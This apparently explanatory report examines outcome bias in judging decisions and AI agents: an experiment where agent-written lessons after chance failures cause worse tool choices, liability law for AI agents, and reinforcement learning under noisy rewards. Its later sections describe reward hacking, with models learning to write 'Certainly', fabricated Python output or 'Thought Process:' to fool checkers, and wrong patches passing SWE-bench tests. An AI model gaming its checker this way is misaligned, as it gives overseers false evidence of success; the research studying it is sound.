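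In one sample workplace, the agent has to export the night's sales records using one of two tools. The first has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. The agent picks the first, but the export fails because the server is temporarily unavailable. The first tool's record is now 202 out of 241, still about 84 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the second. Nakayashiki built every workplace so that one further result could never change which tool was better.

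A model then wrote a lesson from the run. Its instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. ReasoningBank has one set of instructions for successes and another for failures. After a failure, the model has to reflect on why the run failed and suggest ways to prevent this in future, which presupposes that there is something to fix.

A fresh session then picked a tool for the next job, with both tools' records and the last result in view. Nakayashiki varied the note in its memory to see what caused any change:

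| Last run with the better tool | Note in memory | Picked the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| Failed | Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Failed | Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Succeeded | Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% |

Neither the failure nor the lesson had much effect on the models' choice by itself. The models chose wrongly when they read a lesson about a failure just after hearing of one. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure without advice, so hearing about the failure twice may have contributed.

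Some of these switches may have been sensible. In half the workplaces, the record described failures as independent one-off events. In the other half, it contained only the counts, so it was reasonable to consider whether the tool that had just failed was still broken. Nakayashiki found that the last result affected the choice more with the lesson in memory than with the irrelevant fact, by 18.1 percentage points where the record contained only counts and by 4.2 points where it described failures as independent. Only the smaller figure clearly measures error. But the lesson contained no observation that the reader lacked, and readers with the irrelevant fact almost never switched, so the larger figure is hard to attribute to careful reasoning about outages.

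After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models picked it again in only 0.4 per cent of cases with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant fact. The difference may be so small because the success instructions do not ask for a change and the record contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripted runs also differed because the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool. In real use, an agent without such a clear record might well learn to repeat a lucky mistake.

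### Differences between models, and two remedies

The 11 models differed widely around the average of 11.6 per cent. The table shows how often each one picked the worse tool on the next run after the better one had failed by chance. The last two columns show two remedies. With the irrelevant fact in memory, only Qwen 3.8 Max ever picked the worse tool, in 4.3 per cent of cases.

| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with a note on decision quality | Lesson from neutral instructions |
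|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
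| **Average of all 11** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing poor lessons from that of applying lessons poorly. The examples suggest that both can contribute. In one workplace, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. Grok 4.7 titled a lesson "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone", which is bad advice when the averages are the best evidence available. Qwen 3.8 Max gave more sensible advice, to try the other backup tool if the first one fails during a job, but the next session applied it to a new job in which nothing had failed yet.

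A test for suspicious instructions might not have caught the problem. For comparison, Nakayashiki planted a note with an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times. Both models still followed their own mistaken lessons in more than a tenth of cases after a failure.

The first remedy was to add three sentences to the writing instructions, asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat one result as proof either way, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. These instructions apply the ex ante standard, and they cut the average from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. They worked completely for Gemini 3.8 Flash but made no clear difference for Qwen, Kimi or Mistral. In one workplace, Mistral still wrote that a timeout error was a signal to switch tools immediately.

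The second remedy used the same neutral instructions after successes and failures and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. The average fell to 3.1 per cent, and the improvement was clear for every badly affected model except Mistral. The remedy made two changes at once, so it is not yet clear which of them helped. But the result suggests that it may be better to leave out the question "why did this fail?" than to ask it and add a warning.

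### What this might cost in real use

In the sample workplace, the worse tool fails about 24 percentage points more often than the better one. If the lesson causes an extra 11.2 per cent of next runs to use the worse tool, about 2.7 more jobs in 100 will fail. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the increase would be about 8 in 100. These increases apply only after a chance failure, which happens to the better tool in about 16 per cent of runs, so the average increase over all runs would be much lower.

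Real agents could do better or worse than the model did in this experiment. The experiment required the model to name one of exactly two tools and never ran the job. In each session the model read a single lesson once, whereas a working agent may accumulate hundreds and retrieve several that contradict or reinforce one another. The model also had an accurate record of both tools, which many agents lack, and without it the model might have relied on the lesson more. Nobody has measured how often working agents write lessons from bad luck. The experiments on people also differ from real practice, because a hospital reviewer rarely gets a five-sentence case that states the exact risk of death.

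The remedies could also cause mistakes. Every failure in Nakayashiki's workplaces was temporary, so ignoring it was always right. If a supplier had permanently shut down the better tool, the first sign would have been the same error message, and an agent told not to read much into a single result might have kept calling a tool that no longer worked.

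## When a result is evidence about the decision

An agent that ignored every failure would keep calling a tool that had stopped working, and a reviewer who ignored every result would miss similar clues. How much a result reveals about a decision depends on what the reviewer already knows. Baron and Hershey divide information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities into three kinds: *actor information*, which only the decision-maker had at the time; *judge information*, which only the person judging has and which usually includes the result; and *joint information*, which both have.

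Suppose an engineer updates the software behind a company's customer service agent, and the agent then refuses every refund for a day. If her manager doesn't know whether she tested the update first, the failure is some evidence that she didn't, because untested updates fail more often. But if he watched her run the tests, he learns nothing more about her decision from the failure.

Real reviewers seldom know as much as the participants in the outcome-bias experiments did. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident can reasonably guess, at first, that bad decisions caused it. They also think results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive reviewers about what they knew, as Rendulic did.

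### What one failure shows

Bayes' rule gives how strongly a bad result suggests a careless decision. Suppose engineers test 80 per cent of updates properly, and 2 per cent of these fail. They are careless with the other 20 per cent, and 20 per cent of those fail.

Pr(careless | failure) = Pr(failure | careless) × Pr(careless) ÷ Pr(failure)

= 0.20 × 0.20 ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) ≈ 0.71

The same sum is easier to follow with 1,000 updates:

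| | Fail | Succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 16 | 784 |
| **Careless** | 40 | 160 |

Of the 56 failures, 40 follow careless updates, so a failure raises the chance that an update was careless from 20 to 71 per cent. A success lowers it only to 17 per cent, because most careless updates succeed. Failure is strong evidence of carelessness in this case because carelessness makes failure ten times as likely. If careless updates failed 3 per cent of the time, a failure would raise the chance of carelessness only to 27 per cent.

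If a complete and reliable log shows that the engineer ran the tests, the chance that she was careless is zero both before and after the failure, and her update was one of the 2 per cent that fail despite being tested.

Real logs can be wrong. Suppose an engineer can tick a box without running the tests, and the box is ticked for 760 of the 800 careful updates and 20 of the 200 careless ones. An update with a ticked box then has a 2.6 per cent chance of being careless. If the update fails, that chance rises to 21 per cent. The manager then has a good reason to check the test machine's own records, but if he accused the engineer of carelessness, he would probably be wrong.

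The manager can get this calculation wrong in two ways. He may estimate the failure rates after the event, when hindsight makes the failure look more predictable. He should take them from earlier updates instead. He may also count the failure twice, concluding from it that she was probably careless and then marking her down again because the customers got no refunds.

Failures are a good place to look for carelessness. If the manager investigates all 56 failed updates, he finds 40 careless ones, compared with about 11 if he picks 56 updates at random. But if he punishes every failure without looking, he punishes 16 careful engineers and misses 160 careless ones whose updates succeeded. To find them, he has to check some updates that went well. The American military reviews that began only after someone alleged civilian casualties likewise missed careless decisions that led to no allegation.

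Baron and Hershey add that the severity of the harm can be a clue to negligence. This depends on which harms careful work prevents. If testing prevents day-long failures but not brief ones, a day-long failure is stronger evidence of negligence than a brief one. If the damage depends only on how many customers happened to want refunds that day, its size is not evidence of whether the engineer was negligent.

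### What many results show

Decision-makers can also learn about the odds from results. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who knows that half the cards in a deck are red learns nothing from drawing a red one and putting it back. But if they don't know the mix and think every mix is equally likely, drawing a red card raises the chance that the next is red from a half to two-thirds. The good result doesn't make the first decision any wiser, but it should inform the next choice of deck.

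A run of results can be much stronger evidence about a person's habits than one result. At the rates above, if an engineer is either always careful or always careless, ten successful updates in a row lower the chance that she is careless from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Smaller differences take far longer to detect. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is really better than one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It will accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference between two equally good agents, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. The number of trials for each agent is roughly:

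n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each agent |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | about 20 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 95% and 94% | about 8,150 |
| 99.9% and 99.8% | about 23,500 |

With only ten trials each, the 80 per cent agent would do at least as well as the 90 per cent agent 38 per cent of the time. The last row is the most worrying, because people care most about rare disasters and have the fewest of them to count. A training program may run an agent often enough for some of the luck to average out, but an army cannot repeat a bombing decision 23,500 times to find out whether its vetting works.

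The agents may also change before the results come in. A company that gives each agent two comparable jobs every working day needs 20 weeks to reach 200 jobs per agent, and by then it may have replaced both agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. It concludes that insurers cannot use their normal method of offering limited cover and extending it as they collect loss records, because the records will always lag behind the agents. It suggests that insurers use tests of an agent's performance in place of some of the missing records.

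The formula also assumes the trials are independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one fault in a model could cause failures at hundreds of businesses on the same day. An insurer that treated each failure as separate evidence would be far too confident.

### Paying for results when nobody can see the care

In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström gave the best-known argument for paying people by results. An employer who cannot see how much care an employee takes can still tie the employee's pay to something that care affects. Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, a measure belongs in the contract if it adds to what the employer already knows about the employee's care. Otherwise it should be left out, because it would only make the employee's pay more random.

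In the simplest version, the employer is indifferent to risk, the engineer dislikes it, and she can be either careful or careless. The best contract that makes her careful satisfies:

1 ÷ u′(pay) = λ + μ × (1 − Pr(result | careless) ÷ Pr(result | careful))

Here u′ is the value to her of a little more money. It falls as her pay rises, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. λ is set so that the job is worth taking, and μ reflects how hard it is to induce care. After a failure, the last bracket is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = −9. After a success, it is 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.18. So the engineer loses a lot of pay after a failure and gains a little after a success. If the employer can see from a reliable log whether she was careful, he learns nothing more from the result, and her pay should depend on the log alone.

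This resembles the test from Bayes' rule, but its purpose is to give the engineer a reason to be careful. If the contract works, she is careful, so the employer knows that any failure is bad luck rather than a bad decision. He still has to dock her pay for it, because otherwise she would have no reason to run the tests. He also has to pay her more on average to make up for the risk.

In 1980, the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell made a related argument about accidents. Under a *negligence* rule, someone who causes harm pays only if they took too little care, while under *strict liability* they pay regardless of care. Suppose a company earns 25 each time it lets an agent do a job, thorough checks cost 10, and a failure costs a stranger 1,000. At the failure rates above, the expected harm is 20 with checks and 200 without.

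| | Company's average profit under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the job with checks** | 15 | −5 |
| **Does the job without checks** | −175 | −175 |
| **Turns the job down** | 0 | 0 |

Negligence and strict liability both make it unprofitable to skip the checks. But even with checks, the job's total cost exceeds its value. Only strict liability makes the company turn it down, because under negligence the stranger bears the remaining 20. A court applying strict liability must still establish what caused the harm, but it doesn't have to decide how many checks were enough, which is hard when the company knows far more about its agent than the judge does.

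Under strict liability, a customer who expects full compensation has less reason to be careful about which passwords he gives an agent, though courts can reduce the award if he was careless. The rule works only if the company can pay. If its assets were 40, it would pay at most 40 after a failure, so it would earn more by skipping the checks. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from AI will need special arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer for developers and government support.

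### The cost of punishing bad luck

Outcome-based incentives can make people too cautious, especially when the person blamed for failures gets no credit for successes. In the earlier example of old server folders, deleting the 971 with no recent activity was clearly worthwhile, even though one was still in use. An employee who is blamed for the one bad deletion and gets no credit for the other 970 will leave every folder alone. A surgeon is in a similar position if colleagues question every death on the operating table but never ask about patients who died early because nobody operated.

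Companies are less exposed to this problem than their employees. A company that pays for exactly the harm it causes and keeps the profits has a reason to take a risk when the gains exceed the losses. A company may still turn down useful work if much of the benefit goes to the public, if damages far exceed the harm, or if one loss could bankrupt it.

Punishment also gives people a reason to hide failures. An engineer who would lose a month's pay for reporting a fault may fix it quietly, and the next engineer will then repeat it. When good records exist, it is better for the employer to investigate after a bad result and use the records to decide what the engineer deserves. Without such records, the employer has to either punish some engineers unfairly or let some carelessness go unpunished.

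### How the law on AI mixes the two standards

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive combines both ways of judging. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless. But the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, counts too.

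This defence is much narrower than the reasonable commander test, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not what a sensible manufacturer would have. However, in a 1997 case about an older version of the defence, the EU's Court of Justice limited this to knowledge that was accessible. Its adviser, Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know of that researcher's findings.

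In 2001, an English judge read the old defence narrowly in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags did. The judge held that the defence did not protect them, because the risk was known. If courts take the same view of AI, the defence will give developers little protection when an agent deletes the wrong files, because people in the industry know that agents sometimes do this.

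The EU also planned a separate directive on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing.

American law is less settled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays for the damage or how careful developers must be. The difficulty is partly that some laws depend on a state of mind. The main federal hacking law, for example, requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable".

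Several proposals would close this gap by looking mainly at the result. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also regulate conduct by requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, first reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model state bill that limits this approach to catastrophic harm.

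Other proposals depend on what the developer did. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn sets a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer that published a safety protocol and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

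Shavell's argument supports the SAFE draft's focus on third parties. A stranger whose systems an agent breaks into had no chance to test the model and gained nothing from its use, so there is a good case for making the developer pay for the damage, however careful it was. The case is weaker when a business gives the agent bad instructions and suffers the loss itself. The argument does not extend to criminal penalties, because a conviction condemns the developer's conduct, and a careful developer does not deserve that.

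### Moral luck

Some philosophers think results affect blame even when the judge knows everything about the decision. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976. If one drunk driver gets home and another, equally drunk, kills a cyclist, most people blame the second more, although most also believe people are to blame only for what they can control. Nagel thought both attitudes are deeply held and neither is simply a confusion.

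Williams went further with a loosely historical version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas. Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he will become a great artist, and Williams argued that only success could justify his choice. Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which differs from a bystander's sorrow, and people would think less of him if he did not feel it.

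Michael Zimmerman, whose theory of obligation relies on available evidence, has a good reply. He argues that the driver who kills is responsible for more than the driver who gets home, because she is responsible for a death, but she is no more to blame. The death can also give her duties that the other driver doesn't have, such as facing the cyclist's family and paying compensation. The lorry driver's regret makes sense for similar reasons and doesn't imply that he drove badly. The world can be glad of the paintings that came from Gauguin's success, but an equally promising painter who left his family and failed took the same gamble with their lives.

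In 1989 David Lewis offered a different defence of harsher punishment for the driver who kills, suggesting that it might work like a lottery. Both drivers expose themselves to the same chance of a long sentence by driving drunk, and the cyclist's presence determines which of them serves it. Even if that is fair, it does not make the second driver's decision any worse, because both drivers took the same risk.

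Nagel's strongest point against ignoring luck is that it is hard to know where to stop. A driver's temperament, upbringing and invitation to the party were partly luck too, and if we ignore those as well, there may be little left to blame. But this weakens the case for blaming each driver by the same amount, so it is no reason to blame one more than the other for a cyclist neither knew was there.

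## Training on results: when luck averages out and when it does not

A developer can often rerun an AI agent's task thousands of times, whereas a judge who learns that a drunk driver killed a cyclist cannot rerun the drive to see how often it ends in a death. With enough runs, an agent rewarded only for results can learn which choice is best on average, even though many single results are misleading. The odds must also be the same in training as in use, and the reward must measure what the developer wants.

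### How a program learns from rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program lets an agent act, scores what happens and adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In situation x, the agent picks action a with probability π(a | x), which depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training can change. The REINFORCE method, which dates from 1992, changes the parameters in proportion to the *policy gradient*:

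average over runs of (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | x)

Here R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the change in the parameters that would make action a more likely. The *baseline* b is a number to compare the reward with, such as the average reward in that situation.

Nakayashiki's sample workplace has two tools for exporting sales records, which succeed about 84 and 60 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent picks each tool half the time and has a single parameter, and raising that parameter makes it more likely to pick the better tool. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last term in the formula is then +0.5 when the agent picks the better tool and −0.5 when it picks the worse one.

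| What happens | Chance | Push towards the better tool, no baseline | Push with a baseline of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeds | 42% | +0.50 | +0.14 |
| Better tool fails | 8% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Worse tool succeeds | 30% | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| Worse tool fails | 20% | 0 | +0.36 |
| **Average** | | **+0.06** | **+0.06** |

Many single runs push the agent the wrong way. With the baseline, a chance failure of the better tool pushes the agent away from that tool more than a success pushes the agent towards it. But successes are so much more common that, on average, the agent moves towards the better tool.

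### Why the luck cancels

The reward from any run is the average reward for taking that action in that situation, plus or minus luck. Luck defined this way averages zero for each action, so over many runs its effect on the training updates averages out.

Luck that raises or lowers the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does also cancels out, even if its average is not zero. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely, and a bonus that goes to every action pushes each probability up and down equally on average. A baseline is harmless for the same reason. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) explains that subtracting one does not bias the result and usually makes it less noisy. In the table, the baseline cuts the typical spread of a single push from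 0.42 to 0.22, so an equally reliable average takes only about a quarter as many runs.

The situation x contains only what the agent could observe, so the average covers all the cases that looked alike to it. An agent trained on a thousand of Jackson's patients would learn to prescribe drug A, because neither gamble does as well on average. Rewarding outcomes can therefore teach an agent to make the choice that is best by the ex ante standard.

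Forecasting is a hard test of this idea because each event happens only once. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained an agent on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent searched the news and gave a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward came from the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 100 per cent gets a perfect score 70 per cent of the time but averages 0.60, which is worse than the 0.42 average for a forecast of 70 per cent.

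The agent learned to give better probabilities from single results that were partly luck. Training improved its score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), compared with 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability. The outcome it rated most likely happened 50.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.6 per cent.

A small change in the arithmetic can stop luck from averaging out. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same question. Its standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on simulated yes-or-no questions whose answers were partly random. The model learned to forecast either 1 or 99 per cent, the most extreme answers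 it could give, whatever the true odds. Its forecasts were off by about 24 percentage points on average, compared with less than 1 point without the division.

This happens because an unlikely result makes the scores of different forecasts vary more. GRPO then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence just when it is needed. In a test on real gene experiments, a language model trained with the division was also badly overconfident, although it was about as accurate as the others at picking the more likely result. Ye and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

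### When the harm is too rare to show up

Suppose checking a file before deleting it lowers an agent's score by 1 point, while skipping the check carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 points, an average loss of 5 per run. Skipping is therefore worse by 4 points on average. But the chance that 100 runs without a check contain no loss is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, and in those batches skipping looks better by 1 point per run.

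| Runs without a check | Chance that they contain no loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

The other 10 per cent of batches contain at least one loss, and in those batches, skipping loses 50 or more per run. Over an unlimited number of batches, these batches would outweigh the rest. In practice, the program adjusts the agent after every batch, so the agent may drift towards skipping for a long time and then jump back after a loss. Its final behaviour can depend on how recently the last loss occurred. If the developer stops after 20 batches, there is a 14 per cent chance that none of them contained a loss.

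GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose a group contains 100 runs that skip the check and 100 that make it. In 90 per cent of groups there is no loss, so skipping scores 1 higher on average, and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 turns that gap into 2. In about 9 per cent of groups there is one loss, and skipping scores 49 lower on average, but the standard deviation is about 353, so the gap shrinks to 0.14. The program would therefore teach the agent to skip the check, however many groups it used.

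A developer who knows the real odds can make the harm more common in training and the loss from it proportionally smaller. A loss of 50 in one run out of 10 also averages 5 per run, but 100 runs would almost certainly include several such losses. The developer could also reward the check itself, which is a process reward. Both remedies require someone to foresee the harm, and a developer who has never thought of it will not notice that it is missing from the batch.

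### Separating skill from luck within a run

Agents also need many runs because each run gives only one result for a long series of actions. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to that result. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays football badly with children she has never met, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A program that rewards the win would make all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes.

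An ordinary baseline doesn't help much. Before the game, Alice knows nothing about Megan and has to assume a 50 per cent chance of winning, so a win looks much better than expected. After the game she knows how good Megan is. If the baseline includes this knowledge, it predicts a win almost regardless of how Alice plays, and her actions get little credit for it. The formula becomes:

average over runs of (R − b(x, h)) × ∇ log π(a | x)

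Here h is what the program has learned by the end of the run. This method is called *counterfactual credit assignment* because the baseline estimates how the run would have gone, with the same luck, if the agent had acted differently. The method uses hindsight to remove the effect of luck, whereas hindsight usually leads human reviewers to see bad luck as a mistake.

The information in h must not reveal anything about which action the agent took. If an export fails because the server was down, the program can include the server's status in the baseline, as long as the agent's choice of tool does not affect the server. But if it includes the error message "tool A timed out", which shows both the agent's choice and the failure, the baseline will predict the failure exactly. The difference between reward and baseline will then be zero, and the agent will never learn that tool A times out more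 often. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of learned helplessness, because the agent treats every result as chance.

To prevent this, they train a second network to predict the agent's action from the hindsight information, and penalise any information that helps it do so. In one test, the agent saw a number and had to choose the same number, while random noise changed its reward. The ordinary method got much worse as the noise grew, but theirs was mostly unaffected. With very little noise, theirs did worse than it should have, because the hindsight information still contained some information about the action and the method attributed part of the agent's success to chance.

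They also tested a game in which the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the last. Opening the door earns 1. In between, the agent collects ten apples, each worth either 1 or 10 depending on the game. The value of the apples makes the small benefit of the key hard to detect. An ordinary method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 per cent of the time, and the new method learned much faster. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the game.

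### Replaying the run with other actions

A more recent method, from *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), replays parts of a run with fresh choices for some of the agent's actions, then compares the new result with the original. The replay keeps the original chance events for as long as it matches the original run. Each action's credit is its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. This value is a weighted average of the difference the action makes across every combination of keeping or replacing the other actions.

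Li and colleagues tested this on a task of 100 actions designed to separate skill from luck. The first action chooses one of two branches. On the skill branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides between rewards of about those sizes, whatever the agent does next. A lucky run can therefore look as good as a skilled one. At the start of training, when the agent picks its final action at random, both branches earn the same on average, so it has to learn the right final action before it can learn which first action is better.

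In the replays, changing the final action on the luck branch never changes the coin toss, so that action gets no credit. On the skill branch, both the first and the last action get credit.

Without added noise, several existing methods did as well as the new one or slightly better. Li and colleagues attributed the small shortfall to using only one replay per run. They then added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation about three times the reward for skill. With this noise, the new method beat all ten others, and two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed to learn the task. A replay leaves parts of the run unchanged, so the noise from those parts is the same in both versions and cancels when the program subtracts one result from the other.

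With one replay, each round of training took twice as many steps, but the agent needed at most a quarter as many rounds. In a second task with 16 replays per run, the method still needed fewer rounds but did not reduce the total amount of computing. Both tasks are small and artificial, and a computer can replay them at will. An agent that has sent an email to a customer cannot replay the customer's reaction, so for many real tasks the developer would need a good simulation. The same idea can help correct for luck when evaluators compare finished agents.

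### When the odds change after training

Even with perfect credit assignment, an agent learns what works at the odds it saw in training. If the loss of 5,000 occurs once in 10,000 runs in real use, skipping the check loses only 0.5 on average, and an agent that learned to check every time wastes effort. The mismatch is more dangerous when losses are rarer in training than in real use. In a test environment where the deleted files belong to nobody, skipping the check is never penalized, and the agent learns a habit that will do harm when the files are real.

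The information available in training also has to match what the agent will have when it makes real forecasts. Ye and colleagues let their agent read only articles published by the date of each forecast. With access to later articles, it could have earned high rewards by looking up the answers, which it could not do for future events.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, found a related problem with exam questions. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions with two options, where a guess is right half the time, and tested it on questions with ten. It scored 52.4 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for the same model trained on ten options. For a smaller Qwen model, the corresponding scores were 46.7 and 50.1 per cent. Lucky guesses are only part of the explanation, because the researchers suspect that the models had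 adapted too closely to a particular number of options. When they had the Llama model write extra wrong answers to bring the two-option questions up to ten, its score rose to 56.1 per cent.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

In the same study, Guo and colleagues call a reward spurious if a model earns it with flawed reasoning:

Pr(spurious reward) = Pr(right answer | flawed reasoning) × Pr(flawed reasoning)

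A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model that can solve the question gets more reward by reasoning than by guessing, so over many attempts training will favour reasoning. But if the wrong options are obviously silly, a model can get just as much reward by ruling them out without understanding the question, and more attempts will not correct this.

This suggests that the quality of the wrong options matters more than their number, and the results support it. With two options per question, the Llama model scored 49.4 per cent after training with the weakest wrong options and 53.2 per cent after training with those it most often chose.

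A reward can also be wrong because of mistakes by the *checker*, the program or model that decides whether an attempt earns it. Some of these mistakes are random and behave like luck. Suppose a checker accepts a random 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so the agent learns more slowly but in the right direction. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning stops if the gap is zero and reverses if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

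In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors by training a model to write short programs. They inverted the results of whole groups of attempts, chosen at random, and drew new errors each time, so they did not test errors that repeat. With 20 per cent of groups inverted, the model's final score was within 1 percentage point of the score without errors, though the loss could have been almost 3 points, given the uncertainty. With 30 per cent inverted, the model lost about 2 points, and with 40 per cent, much more.

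### When the checker makes the same mistake every time

If a checker always accepts the same wrong answer, the agent is rewarded every time it gives that answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted consistent errors in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid the format and did nearly as well in the end. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and stopped improving too early.

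The word "python" was far worse. The models learned to write something that looked like Python code and then make up its output. One model answered that sum with −33.054 instead of 79.637. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the share of correct answers was 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python". Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage. An error that is rare at first becomes common once the agent learns to trigger it.

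Language models that act as checkers have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning, and 94 per cent of the trained model's answers became the words "Thought Process:". Ordinary software tests can also accept wrong code. In another study, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

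Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the agent can find the error and repeat it. This explains most of the disagreement between studies, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### What leaky tests taught three small models

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass all of them. Another project added about a hundred more tests per task. Zhang registered the main questions in advance, then trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 tasks, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the extra ones. He repeated this five times and ran the whole experiment on two other models.

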